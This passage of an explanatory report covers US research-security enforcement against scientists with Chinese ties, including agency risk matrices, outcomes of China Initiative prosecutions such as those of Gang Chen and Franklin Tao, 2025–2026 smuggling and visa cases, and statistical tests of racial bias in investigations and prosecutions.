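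Wang could still be charged. In April 2025 his lawyer said that no criminal charges were pending against him or Ma (Vicens, *Cybersecurity professor targeted by FBI has not been detained, lawyer says*). A year later the Indiana Daily Student reported that there were still no charges, but that the couple were living with the uncertainty. By then Wang was a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Ma was still in the United States. She told the newspaper that Indiana University had treated her husband as guilty before any proper investigation, and called her own dismissal "termination by association".

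Indiana may have had evidence against Wang that it could not discuss during a criminal investigation. That would not explain why it dismissed Ma, and neither the warrants nor the newspaper's account describes any misconduct by her.

### Matching the response to the risk

A scientist who honestly discloses a foreign tie can also lose a grant if the agency considers the tie too risky. NIH published a decision matrix in August 2024 to make these judgments more predictable. It describes when NIH will contact an institution and when it will require safeguards, recommend them or ask for none. GAO reports that the factors include membership in a malign talent program, foreign funding and foreign affiliations. For a financial conflict, the safeguards include disclosing it publicly, changing the research plan and reducing the scientist's stake.

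The Defense Department introduced a matrix in 2023 and replaced it in May 2025, according to COGR. DARPA, its advanced research agency, dropped its own scoring system to adopt the 2023 version. If a first review finds a factor that may need safeguards, grant managers examine the proposal again. An institution can appeal the outcome to a senior Pentagon official. The department's branches are still writing supplements to fit their own risk tolerance, so one branch could accept a visiting post that another would not.

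NSF's TRUST pilot is less developed and does not yet specify risk factors, risk levels, deadlines or rights of appeal. NSF told GAO that it currently decides on safeguards case by case, and these can range from extra training or travel restrictions to removing a researcher from the project. It is reasonable for NSF to learn from the pilot before fixing the rules, but scientists in the pilot can't know in advance what consequences a disclosure will have for them.

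Predictable consequences should make honesty safer. Scientists have less reason to hide a visiting post if they expect that disclosing it will probably lead to a changed research plan than if they fear losing their career. But the matrices do not bind employers. Even if NIH asked only for a minor safeguard, a nervous university could still replace the lead investigator.

JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers 'Trusted Asians' Support But Cases, Questions Linger* reports that Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH's director, presented the matrix as part of an effort to "repair our relationships" with Asian researchers. NIH did not answer when the publication asked whether the matrix changed how the agency handled allegations.

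### Correcting an old omission

Scientists who discover an omission in their disclosures can ask their institution to correct it, and GAO says that less serious violations at NIH typically lead to an administrative fix. Since 2022 the Justice Department has also treated voluntary correction as a factor against prosecution. Neither practice guarantees leniency for a scientist who comes forward about a large foreign grant.

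In 2021 officials discussed an amnesty that would have let academics disclose past foreign funding without punishment, but the government did not adopt it. An amnesty might have uncovered private contracts and bank accounts that no search of published papers could find, and it would have given people who had misread the old rules a safe way to correct their disclosures. It would also have rewarded scientists who had knowingly taken a second salary, which would have been unfair to honest applicants who may have lost grants to them. A narrower version could have forgiven the failure to disclose but still required repayment for duplicated work.

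NIH's cases led to three convictions and 122 departures from jobs, so most scientists had more to fear from their employers than from a court. To bring many hidden ties into the open, an amnesty would have needed promises from universities and funding agencies as well as from prosecutors.

### Have scientists changed what they disclose?

Some have, but there is no good evidence that the graded responses are the reason. NIH's contacted cases peaked in 2019, five years before it published the matrix. Its newer requirement that institutions train senior researchers in disclosure is meant to reduce unintentional omissions, but NIH has reported no results. University officials told GAO that the common forms and other guidance had made disclosure clearer and less burdensome, which is encouraging but does not show whether disclosures became more accurate.

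Fear of enforcement may have had more effect. Jiaxing Huang, a materials scientist who left Northwestern for a Chinese university in 2021, told The Daily Northwestern that he had practiced "comprehensive overdisclosure" on his grant applications. He said it made him feel better, but he didn't know whether it had made any other difference.

NIH may have become more selective. By the 2024 edition of the summary by Valdez and colleagues, it had contacted institutions regarding 40 percent of the scientists named in allegations, but the cases it added over the next 20 months equal 16 percent of the number of new allegations. The matrix could have caused this drop by screening out minor concerns. But NIH may not have finished assessing the newest allegations, and recent ones may be weaker than those from 2018 and 2019. Over the same 20 months, the number of scientists who had resigned or lost their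 jobs rose by six, though some of those six may have come from older cases.

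## How did the criminal cases against researchers end?

Prosecutors rarely won when their main accusation was that a scientist had left a foreign post or grant off a research form. They did better when the scientist had hidden income from the tax authorities or lied to investigators. Of the 15 scientists in the table below, six ended up with a conviction. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022, but by 2026 defense lawyers were describing a second campaign that did not use the name. Its known charges mostly concern smuggling and visas.

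### No fixed definition of a case

The China Initiative was a set of priorities for prosecutors and FBI agents, not a new law. The Justice Department announced some cases as part of it and kept a web page of examples, but it never published a definition of what qualified. Anyone calculating a success rate therefore has to decide first which cases to count.

MIT Technology Review made the best-known attempt to count the cases in December 2021. Its reporters worked from court records and the Justice Department's web page, which the department revised after they asked about it. They found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, roughly a quarter of whom had been convicted. Many cases were still open, and some defendants were in China, out of reach of American courts, so the figure does not mean that prosecutors lost three-quarters of their trials. The count also includes hackers and companies, which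 makes it a poor measure of how cases against scientists ended.

The FBI had been investigating Chinese economic espionage well before the initiative. Peter Toren, a former federal prosecutor who now defends scientists accused of such crimes, told the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology that ten years earlier the focus had been on countries like France, Russia and Israel. He thought the focus had shifted partly because extra resources were aimed at China and partly because China was stealing trade secrets more aggressively than other countries.

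Economic espionage is hard to prove because prosecutors must show that someone took a trade secret and meant to benefit a foreign government. Research-integrity cases allege undisclosed ties or false statements, not spying or theft, and can start from a foreign contract and a grant form that omits it. Prosecutors brought more and more of these cases. Thomas (2022), in *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter*, reports that tips had overwhelmed the 20-person office of NSF's inspector general, Allison Lerner, since 2017. Research security made up more than 60 percent of the office's caseload, and the FBI's inquiries alone could have kept one employee busy full-time.

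The scientists' cases are easier to follow one by one. The table lists some of the best documented.

| Scientist | American employer or host | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao-Jiang Li | Emory University | Pleaded guilty to filing a false tax return, May 2020 |
| Song Guo Zheng | Ohio State University | Pleaded guilty to false statements, November 2020 |
| Qing Wang | Cleveland Clinic | Charges dropped, July 2021 |
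| Five Chinese researchers | Four in California, one elsewhere | Visa charges dropped, July 2021 |
| Anming Hu | University of Tennessee | Acquitted by the judge, September 2021 |
| Charles Lieber | Harvard University | Convicted by a jury, December 2021 |
| Gang Chen | MIT | Charges dismissed, January 2022 |
| Simon Ang | University of Arkansas | Plea deal for lying to investigators, January 2022 |
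| Zhengdong Cheng | Texas A&M University | Pleaded guilty to false statements, September 2022 |
| Mingqing Xiao | Southern Illinois University | Cleared of lying to NSF, sentenced over a bank account, September 2022 |
| Franklin Tao | University of Kansas | Last conviction reversed, July 2024 |

Without the five visa cases, which had nothing to do with grants, the government convicted six of ten scientists. But only two of the six, Zheng and Cheng, admitted lying to a funding agency to get or use a grant.

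### What prosecutors had to prove

Most research-integrity cases relied on a broad federal law against false statements. Moritz (2024), in *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, the appeals-court ruling that ended Tao's case, lists what the government must prove:

- The defendant made a statement.
- The statement was false, and the defendant knew it.
- The defendant made it knowingly and willfully.
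- It concerned a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction.
- It was material, meaning able to influence the agency's decision.

No one at the agency needs to have believed or even read the statement, but there must have been a real decision that it could have influenced.

Wire fraud carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for a false statement. Prosecutors must show that the defendant used electronic communications in a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property. A grant is money, but a scientist who did the promised research can argue that the agency got what it paid for. This kind of argument helped both Hu and Tao.

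It would probably help them less today. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* that a person who lies to win a contract can be guilty of fraud even without intending to cause the other side a financial loss. The case involved a contractor who painted bridges, but the reasoning could extend to a scientist who hides a foreign post to win a grant and then does excellent work. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent and materiality.

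Tax and bank-report charges don't involve the funding agency. It is a crime to willfully sign a tax return that is wrong about something material, such as income. Americans must also report foreign bank accounts if the combined balance goes above $10,000 at any time in the year, and willfully failing to do so is a separate crime. Prosecutors need to establish whether the money existed and whether the scientist knew it had to be reported, not what a grant form meant in 2017.

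### Gang Chen and Qing Wang

A case failed most simply when the scientist had no duty to disclose the item. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a nanoengineering professor at MIT, of hiding ties to China from the Energy Department, in part by leaving them out of a 2017 grant application. According to Thomas, they reportedly dropped the case only after the Energy Department told them that Chen had not been required to disclose those activities and that knowing about them would not have changed its decision to fund him. The false-statement theory therefore failed on both duty and materiality. A judge dismissed all the charges on January 20, 2022.

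Before charging anyone, prosecutors could have asked the Energy Department what its form required. Chen later accused them of twisting evidence and failing to obtain, consider or turn over information in his favor. He also argued that their theory could apply to thousands of professors who had not listed routine professional activities abroad because nobody had required them to.

Prosecutors offered him a deal that would have ended the case sooner without a guilty plea, but he feared that it would not clear his name and that they might use information from him against other people. MIT stood by him, but his research program fell apart in the year after his arrest as his postdoctoral researchers moved to other groups.

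The Cleveland Clinic fired Qing Wang, a researcher there, immediately after he was arrested on charges of hiding from NIH that he had a Chinese affiliation and Chinese funding. Wang's lawyer said he had disclosed the affiliation. The Justice Department dropped the case in July 2021.

### Anming Hu

Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, had a second post at a Chinese university. Prosecutors accused him of hiding that post to get around a federal law that bars NASA from funding joint work with China. The question was whether he had meant to cheat NASA.

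Hu's trial in June 2021 ended in a mistrial because the jurors could not agree. It also embarrassed the FBI, whose lead agent admitted on the stand that he had used false information about Hu during the investigation. The government planned to try Hu again, but the judge acquitted him in September. According to Thomas, the judge was not convinced that Hu had hidden a minor affiliation to evade NASA's restriction.

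The university had fired Hu when he could not renew his work authorization. After the acquittal, it promised to rehire and compensate him.

In Hu's case, much depended on what the university had told its staff. A rule against funding China does not obviously apply to an American university that employs someone with a part-time post in China, and a professor who doesn't know the rule covers his situation can't be trying to evade it. The prosecutors' evidence concerned the omission, but they had to prove intent to defraud separately.

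### Franklin Tao

Tao's case did the most to clarify the law, and it is the hardest for critics of the enforcement to dismiss as a mix-up over forms. He was a tenured chemist at the University of Kansas with grants from NSF and the Energy Department. The investigation began after a visiting scholar, angry about an authorship dispute, demanded $300,000 from him and threatened to report him as a "tech spy". When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip and later impersonated other people to make more accusations.

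The FBI found no espionage, but it did find that Tao had been negotiating a five-year, full-time professorship at Fuzhou University under a Chinese talent program. He recruited students for a laboratory there, prepared Chinese grant applications and had a member of his Kansas team collect equipment prices. When he asked a Kansas colleague whether he could split an appointment between two universities, he said the other one was in Germany. He acknowledged to a friend that staying silent would be "problematic" if anyone looked into it. In September 2018 he submitted his university's annual form on outside interests and time commitments with the disclosure section blank.

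The government charged the Kansas researcher with ten crimes: three false statements and seven counts of wire fraud. It withdrew two charges before trial. In spring 2022, after hearing more than 30 witnesses, the jury convicted him on four counts and acquitted him on four. In September 2022 the trial judge threw out the three fraud convictions because prosecutors had not shown that he schemed to deprive the university or the agencies of money or property. According to ABC News' *Court voids last conviction of Kansas researcher*, the judge let the remaining conviction stand, for a false statement involving the blank form, and sentenced him to time served.

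On July 11, 2024, the appeals court reversed Tao's conviction by two votes to one. Moritz, writing for the majority, assumed that the form was false and asked what agency decision it could have influenced. NSF had received a proposal in October 2017 and the Energy Department had received one in December. Both had approved the money before Tao filled in the form, and the university never applied for more on his behalf, so there was no funding decision for the form to influence. The university also never sent the form, an internal document, to either agency.

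The government also argued that the blank form had stopped the university from managing a conflict of interest as NSF required. But NSF's conflict policy covered only financial interests above $10,000 that the research might affect, not commitments of time. Prosecutors had offered no evidence that Tao had such an interest, and they never proved that he had signed a final contract with Fuzhou or that it had paid him. The Energy Department had no conflict policy.

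Moritz was also unpersuaded by the government's claim that the agencies had suspended the grants once the truth came out. They had done so shortly after the researcher's indictment, and the court said the claim "borders on misrepresentation". If such suspensions could prove that a statement was material, the court said, prosecutors could make any statement material by charging someone over it.

Judge Mary Briscoe dissented. She thought Tao's statement was material because the agencies were funding his research at the time and would have wanted to know about a competing commitment. The same court had earlier held that a lie can be material even if the official has already made up their mind, and she saw no requirement that a proposal be pending. The majority replied that an official's private opinion is different from a decision the agency has already taken. This seems the better reading,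 since a statement cannot influence a finished decision. Still, Briscoe had a point about the agencies' interests, because a grant runs for years and an agency may have good reasons to step in if the lead researcher moves abroad.

The ruling does not establish that hiding a foreign job is legal, since the result might have been different if Tao had submitted the same blank form while a proposal was pending. NSF has also narrowed the gap the ruling exposed by requiring updates during a grant. A researcher in Tao's position would now have to make a statement directly to NSF while the agency still had a decision to make.

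### The visa cases

Over two days in July 2021, the Justice Department dropped charges against five Chinese researchers it had accused of hiding ties to the Chinese military when they applied for visas. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) counted these five, together with Wang and Hu, as seven failed prosecutions in less than three months.

In one of the cases, the department said only that dropping the charge was "in the interest of justice". Thomas reports a more practical reason, that the researchers had already been detained for longer than their likely sentences. A court filing shortly before the dismissals also revealed a problem with the evidence, which was that FBI analysts had doubted whether the visa form's question about military service was clear to civilian scientists at Chinese military universities. A scientist can wear a uniform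 to work at a military hospital without considering the job military service.

These researchers were accused of telling the State Department something false about their past, rather than of leaving a grant off a form. But their cases had the same weakness as several grant cases. To prove a lie, prosecutors first had to show that the question had a clear answer and that the person knew it.

### What the convictions had in common

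Charles Lieber, the chair of Harvard's chemistry department, was the most prominent scientist the government convicted. Wuhan University of Technology had promised him up to $50,000 a month, plus living expenses and more than $1 million for a laboratory. The jury took less than three hours to convict him on two counts of lying about his ties to the Thousand Talents Program, two of filing false tax returns and two of failing to report a Chinese bank account.

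Lieber made his false statements in answer to questions from Defense Department investigators and from Harvard, which was preparing a reply to NIH. Materiality was much easier to show than in Tao's case because an official was waiting for an answer about the tie. Lieber had also admitted in a recorded FBI interview that he had taken payments in cash. Thomas thought the evidence suggested that Lieber had been careless about his work in China and about investigators, rather than that he had set out to exploit American institutions. In April 2023 the judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine.

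Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatology specialist at Ohio State, received the longest sentence of the group. He admitted lying to obtain about $4.1 million in NIH grants while hiding his Chinese posts and support. FBI agents arrested him in May 2020 as he changed planes in Alaska on his way to China. A year later, a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison and ordered him to repay more than $3.4 million to NIH. His case is the clearest example of the conduct officials had warned about in 2018: overlapping work, large sums and a form that was plainly wrong under the old rules.

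Xiao-Jiang Li, a neuroscientist at Emory, also worked for Chinese institutions and had NIH grants, but he pleaded guilty only to a tax offense, for leaving at least $500,000 of foreign income off his returns. He received a year of probation and paid about $35,000 to the tax authorities. His conviction, Lieber's and Zheng's are probably the three criminal convictions in NIH's tally of its cases.

The other three convictions are weaker evidence that scientists deceived funding agencies. Simon Ang, an engineer at Arkansas, agreed to a year in prison for lying to investigators about Chinese patents that named him as an inventor. In exchange, prosecutors dropped the fraud charges about undisclosed business ties and talent-program money, so no jury considered them.

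*'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022) describes the other two. Zhengdong Cheng, a materials scientist at Texas A&M, admitted making false statements in an application to NASA. He agreed to 13 months in prison, which he had already served, a $20,000 fine and repayment of an $86,876 grant. Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois, went to trial. The jury acquitted him of lying to NSF about a Chinese university but convicted him of not reporting a Chinese bank account on his tax returns. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison, but the judge gave him a year of probation and a $600 fine.

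In nearly all of these cases, the government had evidence that the scientist had personally received money or had answered a direct question falsely. Neither depends much on the wording of a grant form. The failed cases more often depended on whether a form required the scientist to disclose an affiliation.

Four of the six scientists pleaded guilty, which settles their legal responsibility but doesn't show how a jury would have seen the evidence. Cheng's plea deal let him go home, while a trial could have sent him back to prison. Chen had a salary and a supportive employer, but still found it hard to decide whether to accept an offer that required no guilty plea. A scientist in jail would feel much more pressure to accept a deal.

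### Why did the department end the program?

Matthew Olsen returned to the Justice Department in November 2021, began reviewing the initiative soon afterward, and announced its end about a month after Chen's case collapsed. He said the department needed a strategy that was not organized around a single country, because countries other than China, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, were also becoming more aggressive. He still described the Chinese government as the most serious threat, and he did not present the decision as an admission that the prosecutions had been wrong.

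Olsen's other reasons were about trust. Civil rights groups had told him that the program fed suspicion of people of Chinese descent, and universities had told him that the grant cases were frightening scientists. He treated this as a security problem as well as a matter of fairness, because people who distrust the department, including those the Chinese government targets, are less likely to help it.

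For academic cases, he set a test that seemed to address the reasons earlier cases had failed. The department's National Security Division would assess the evidence of intent and materiality, and the connection to national or economic security. If a case fell short, the government could use civil or administrative penalties instead of criminal charges.

These standards did not end the cases already under way. Tao's trial opened the following month, and Olsen's name is on the government's brief defending the conviction that the appeals court reversed in 2024. Had the new test been in place earlier, it might have stopped prosecutors from charging Tao, since the FBI had found no spying and it was doubtful that the blank form was material.

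### The case for bringing it back

Supporters of the initiative argue that critics judge it by its worst category of cases. The Justice Department used to say that about 80 percent of its economic-espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Some of the cases against engineers and companies were strong. In 2019, for example, a jury convicted Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer, on 18 counts for a scheme to send semiconductor chips with military uses to China. Supporters say that bad charges against a few professors were little reason to end a program that also covered such crimes.

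They can also argue that an acquittal does not make the conduct acceptable. Tao misled colleagues about his plans, and the government lost because of what the rules said and when he signed the form. If a country thinks such behavior is dangerous, it may want to give prosecutors the expertise to build better cases and clear instructions to do so.

In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 for a bill that would have created a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, in the Justice Department's National Security Division. The Senate never voted on it. House appropriators tried again in 2025 through the department's spending bill.

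It is unclear what a restored program would add. Olsen kept every criminal law the initiative had used, and the department went on prosecuting espionage and export violations. A named program can direct money and attention, which may matter a lot in a large bureaucracy. But it can also push prosecutors to find cases that fit the name, which was a large part of the problem with the academic prosecutions. Supporters would have a stronger argument if they proposed to keep Olsen's tests of intent and materiality.

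### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

By June 2026, some lawyers thought the government had restored the China Initiative in practice, although Congress had not restored the name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now at a Boston law firm, told an online panel that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Seth (2026) reports in *‘China Initiative 2.0’* that Fisher had seen a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Many of his clients had had their homes searched or been stopped at the border. Most of the investigations had not led to charges.

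Fisher sees only the people who hire lawyers, and the Asian American Scholar Forum, which organized the panel, campaigns against such investigations. His account is useful because an investigation without charges leaves few public records. It suggests that a count of prosecutions will miss much of the new enforcement. Samson (2026) reports in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* that immigration lawyers and civil rights advocates share his view.

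The charges that have become public are different from those of 2018 to 2022. Several involve early-career scientists and biological samples, and many of the researchers worked at the University of Michigan:

- Yunqing Jian pleaded guilty to smuggling a biological pathogen and lying to FBI agents about it. The court sentenced her to time served, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced for Smuggling*.
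- Chengxuan Han, a visiting scientist from Wuhan, received a sentence of time served, three months, for three smuggling charges and for lying to customs officers. The department announced it in *Alien from Wuhan, China Sentenced for Smuggling Biological Materials into the U.S*.
- Xu Bai, Fengfan Zhang and Zhiyong Zhang faced charges of helping Han. A judge dismissed them on February 5, 2026.
- At Indiana University, a biology researcher named Xiang pleaded guilty to smuggling DNA from *E. coli* bacteria in a mislabeled package.

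Xiang's case shows why such charges are easier to prove than research-integrity cases. Border officers questioned him when he returned from a research trip to Britain. According to the Justice Department, he first denied knowing about any smuggling, then admitted that the shipping label was intentionally wrong. Nobody had to interpret a grant form, and he had given the false answer directly to a federal officer. The officers ended his visa immediately, and the FBI arrested him. The department also told the court that he belonged to the Chinese Communist Party and had lied to immigration officials about it.

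A falsely labeled shipment is not necessarily dangerous. *E. coli* is one of the most common organisms in biology labs, and plasmids, the loops of bacterial DNA that prosecutors said Han had hidden in a book, are routine research material. Jian's fungus is more worrying because it causes blight in crops. Customs rules let officials, rather than the scientist, judge the risk, which is a good reason to enforce them. But the short sentences suggest that the courts did not consider these researchers a grave threat.

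The three dismissals caused a dispute among people who want tougher enforcement. White (2026) reports in *China's government intervenes to show Michigan scientists were carrying worms* that China's government helped get the charges dropped. *U.S. Prosecution of Chinese Scientists May Have Been Abandoned in Negotiations* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, relays the defense lawyers' account that the Chinese consulate in Chicago had persuaded the department to drop the charges. Neither the department nor the consulate had commented at the time. FDD called the dismissal a sign that the United States was unwilling to protect its universities. It wants several departments to screen more academics with clear or suspected ties to Beijing, and to block joint projects with Chinese institutions that work with the military.

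FDD is right that governments should not bargain over prosecutions. Prosecutors should have dropped the case without being asked if it was weak, and a foreign consulate should not have been able to end it if it was sound. FDD's claim of "strong evidence" of military links is less convincing. Most of the evidence it cites concerns Han, her former university and a dean she had worked with there. It gives no comparable evidence about the three scientists whose charges were dismissed.

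Prosecutors have also returned to cases involving visa applications. In May 2026, investigators accused Chuan Wang, a former University of Michigan researcher, of claiming modest jobs on his applications although he was publicly known in China for his work on military drones (Terrill, 2026, *Former University of Michigan researcher accused of hiding Chinese military drone ties*). If the evidence supports the accusation, this case would be stronger than those that collapsed in 2021, because a false description of one's own job is harder to blame on an unclear question.

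Critics see the prosecutions as a single campaign. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which strongly opposes them, summarized an investigation by the journal *Science* that placed one FBI agent at the center of all the cases. The site also said that Indiana University biologist Roger Innes had faced retaliation, and noted that the original initiative had mainly pursued senior professors. Junior scientists on temporary visas are in a weaker position because officials can end their stay without proving anything to a jury.

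### Danhao Wang

Danhao Wang, a 31-year-old semiconductor researcher at Michigan, died by suicide in March 2026, the day after federal officers questioned him. He had worked at the university since 2022. *What happened before Chinese scientist Wang Danhao took his life* (Ling, 2026) reports that he had accepted a faculty position at his old university in Hefei and planned to return to China in May and marry that summer.

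The campus police report became public in September after two Detroit newspapers requested it. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *Campus police report sheds new light on suicide* (2026), two Homeland Security officers came to Wang's house on March 18. One offered to reschedule, but Wang wanted to talk, and they spoke for about half an hour in a coffee shop. The next morning he spent two and a half hours with John Minock, a defense lawyer who had represented other Chinese researchers at the university. Minock found him extremely anxious and tried to reassure him. That night Wang told a friend that his lawyer had said it was "nothing serious", and he died within hours.

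The police report omits the officers' questions, so it does not show whether they suspected Wang of anything, or whether the interview concerned his research, his visa or his plans to leave. The World Socialist Web Site blames his death on a political campaign by federal agencies and university administrators. The timing makes it reasonable to think that the questioning frightened him badly, but the police report does not establish why he died. Advocates quoted in CBS News' *Investigation underway after Chinese researcher at University of Michigan found dead* called the case "not an isolated incident".

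## Were scientists of Chinese descent treated unfairly?

Scientists of Asian descent made up about three-quarters of the people whose employers NIH contacted, and nearly nine in ten China Initiative defendants were of Chinese heritage. There is no good evidence that NIH judged or punished Asian scientists more harshly than white scientists after receiving an allegation. The evidence of bias is stronger for criminal prosecutions, because trade-secret charges against people with Chinese names failed more often. Officials also looked much harder for ties to China than to other countries, which makes sense for only some of the harms they feared.

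### Who came under investigation

NIH invites scientists to state their race in a personal profile. Valdez and colleagues used the answers to break down the 273 contacted cases.

| Source of the case | Asian | White | Other or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff (135) | 105 (78%) | 25 (19%) | 5 |
| Institutions (85) | 54 (64%) | 25 (29%) | 6 |
| FBI (53) | 43 (81%) | 3 (6%) | 7 |
| All (273) | 202 (74%) | 53 (19%) | 18 |

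"Asian" also covers people of Indian, Korean or Japanese descent. NIH doesn't record national origin, so these figures don't show how many of the 202 were of Chinese descent.

GAO analyzed NIH's records of 657 allegations from 2017 to 2024, 570 of which involved China. After adjusting for citizenship and the year of the allegation, it found a statistically significant association between race and being investigated. But the share of cases with a serious violation did not differ significantly by race, and neither race nor citizenship made a significant difference to who resigned or lost their job.

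The first finding is weaker than it sounds, because the records cover only people who already faced an allegation. To work out whether Asian scientists ran a higher risk of investigation, GAO would have needed to know how many Asian and white scientists NIH funds, and ideally how many in each group have foreign posts or grants. For example, suppose Asian scientists were a quarter of the scientists NIH funds but half of those with foreign posts. If an agency chose scientists with foreign posts at random, about half the people it investigated would be Asian.

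### The outcome test

GAO's comparison of serious violations is a form of outcome test. The idea is that officials who are prejudiced against a group will pursue its members on weaker evidence, so a larger share of those cases will fail.

An agency might investigate 100 Asian scientists and 20 white ones and find violations by 80 percent of each group. We would expect equal rates if it had required equally strong evidence before opening a case against anyone in either group. If it had found violations by only 60 percent of the Asian scientists, the lower rate would suggest that it had opened cases against them on weaker evidence.

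Equal rates can still hide a double standard, because an average mixes strong cases with weak ones. For example, the agency might have had very strong leads on 80 of the Asian scientists, 76 of which proved right, and flimsy leads on the other 20, only four of which proved right. It might have opened all 20 white cases on fairly good leads, 16 of which proved right, and ignored every flimsy lead about a white scientist. Both groups would then have a rate of 80 percent, even though the agency had investigated only Asian scientists on flimsy evidence.

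The test also leaves out people nobody investigates. Suppose 500 scientists are hiding posts in China and another 500 are hiding posts in Germany. The agency follows up 100 leads about China and confirms 80, then follows up 10 about Germany and confirms eight. The confirmation rate is 80 percent for both countries, but a scientist hiding a Chinese post has a 16 percent chance of being exposed, compared with 1.6 percent for one hiding a German post.

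Unequal rates of serious violations wouldn't prove bias either. NIH found serious violations in 96 percent of the FBI's cases and 81 percent of those its own staff identified. A group that appears more often in the FBI's cases could therefore have a higher rate even if everyone applied the same standard.

GAO's result also depends on what counts as a case. GAO, unlike NIH, uses "no violation" for allegations that NIH closed without contacting anyone, so its violation rates seem to include cases dropped early. This could hide a difference between the groups. Suppose NIH received 200 allegations about Asian scientists, contacted institutions about 100 and confirmed 80. It received 50 about white scientists, contacted institutions about 22 and confirmed 20. The violation rate would be 40 percent of allegations for both groups. But among cases where NIH contacted institutions, it would be 80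 percent for Asian scientists and 91 percent for white scientists, which would hint that NIH had contacted the Asian scientists' institutions on weaker evidence.

NIH could check this by publishing violations by race for its contacted cases. But with 202 Asian and 53 white scientists, their violation rates would have to differ by roughly ten percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant.

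GAO said that demographic data alone cannot prove or disprove discrimination, and concluded only that NIH's data did not indicate discrimination in the outcomes of its reviews. This limited conclusion seems right. The result is decent evidence against a large racial gap in how NIH handled allegations, but it can't explain why so many of the allegations concerned Asian scientists.

### Was it fair to focus on China?

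NIH attributes the large share of Asian scientists to China's recruiting mainly ethnic Chinese scientists. Valdez and colleagues call that share "not surprising" given the well-known recruiting efforts of China's government and institutions. NIH (2025) testified to Congress that it applies its reviews "without discrimination or assumptions tied to national origin or identity".

A chapter from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, supports part of this explanation. It says that Chinese intelligence has long tried to recruit ethnic Chinese, mainly because of shared language and culture, but that more recent cases suggest it has broadened its recruitment to other people. NIH's figures fit that account. Only 30 of the 273 contacted cases concerned countries other than China, so even if all 30 involved white scientists, at least 23 of the 53 white scientists must have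 come under suspicion over China, and an investigator who relied on ancestry would have missed them.

Critics answer that NIH found mostly Chinese ties because it was looking for them, and that nobody examined comparable ties to other countries as closely. There is very little evidence to test this. Valdez and colleagues do not name the countries in the other 30 cases. No published search for hidden posts in Britain, Germany or Israel seems to match the effort devoted to China, so such posts could be rare or common but unnoticed.

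GAO found that NIH's cases about other countries were about as likely to end in a violation as its cases about China. This gives the critics some support, because NIH might well have found more violations if it had looked harder elsewhere. But NIH doesn't seem to have ignored the allegations it received about other countries, since China accounted for 87 percent of allegations in GAO's data and 89 percent of contacted cases by June 2026. The allegations were already imbalanced when they reached NIH's reviewers, though NIH's own staff had raised many of them.

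Whether the focus on China was fair depends on which harm the agencies wanted to prevent. If NIH and a foreign foundation both pay for the same experiment, American taxpayers lose the same amount whether the foundation is German or Chinese. A professor who spends two months a year in Munich is away from the American laboratory for as long as one who spends them in Shanghai. If the aim was to prevent duplicate funding and overcommitment, NIH should have looked for ties to Germany as well as China.

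Military use of research and pressure from security services are better reasons to treat China differently. Congress accepted that distinction when it limited the definition of malign talent programs to those linked to four countries. These concerns justify looking at a scientist's ties to Chinese institutions, but not at the scientist's ancestry. NSF's ban on searches by name or nationality follows this principle.

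NSF could test the critics' claim without much extra work, using the matching system it already has. It could search all of one year's awards for undisclosed posts in China and in several allied countries, apply the same rules to each country, and publish how many it confirmed for each.

### Were the prosecutions biased?

Yeh's *DOJ scraps the China Initiative* reports that MIT Technology Review found nearly 90 percent of people charged under the program were of Chinese heritage. They bore most of the program's burden, but the percentage alone is poor evidence of bias, because a program aimed at China would be expected to charge many people with Chinese backgrounds.

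Lewis (2021), a law professor at Seton Hall University, makes a similar point about trade-secret cases. A high share of Chinese defendants could mean that investigators watch people of Chinese descent more closely, or that China is responsible for a large share of the theft and relies on people of Chinese descent to commit it. The share of prosecutions doesn't show which explanation is right because it leaves out thefts that nobody detected or prosecuted.

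The outcomes of the cases are more informative. In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), Andrew Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, examined 136 cases from 1997 to 2015 against 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act, which makes stealing trade secrets a federal crime. He used defendants' names to classify them by race because court records rarely give it. He called defendants "possibly innocent" if a jury acquitted them, prosecutors dropped all charges, or they pleaded guilty only to false statements and received probation.

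*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) extended the work to 190 cases and 276 defendants, with slightly broader rules for minor convictions. Kim led the study with the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans.

| Result | First study, 1997–2015 | Second study, 1996–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly innocent, Western names | 11% | 11% |
| Possibly innocent, Chinese names | 21% | 25% |
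| Possibly innocent, all Asian names | 22% | 26% |
| Average sentence, Western names | 11 months | 12 months |
| Average sentence, Chinese names | 25 months | 27 months |

Kim suggested that prosecutors may honestly overrate ambiguous evidence when it fits their image of a Chinese spy, and so bring charges too early. In 2015, for example, armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, on charges based on the claim that he had emailed secret designs for a "pocket heater" to China. The designs were for a different device and were publicly available. Prosecutors dropped the charges after learning this, which Xi could have told them before the arrest if they had asked.

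Kim also considered innocent explanations. Prosecutors might charge someone early because they fear the person will flee to China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. They might drop charges in exchange for testimony, or because a judge has excluded important evidence. The longer sentences could reflect more serious thefts, but Kim couldn't measure how serious the thefts were.

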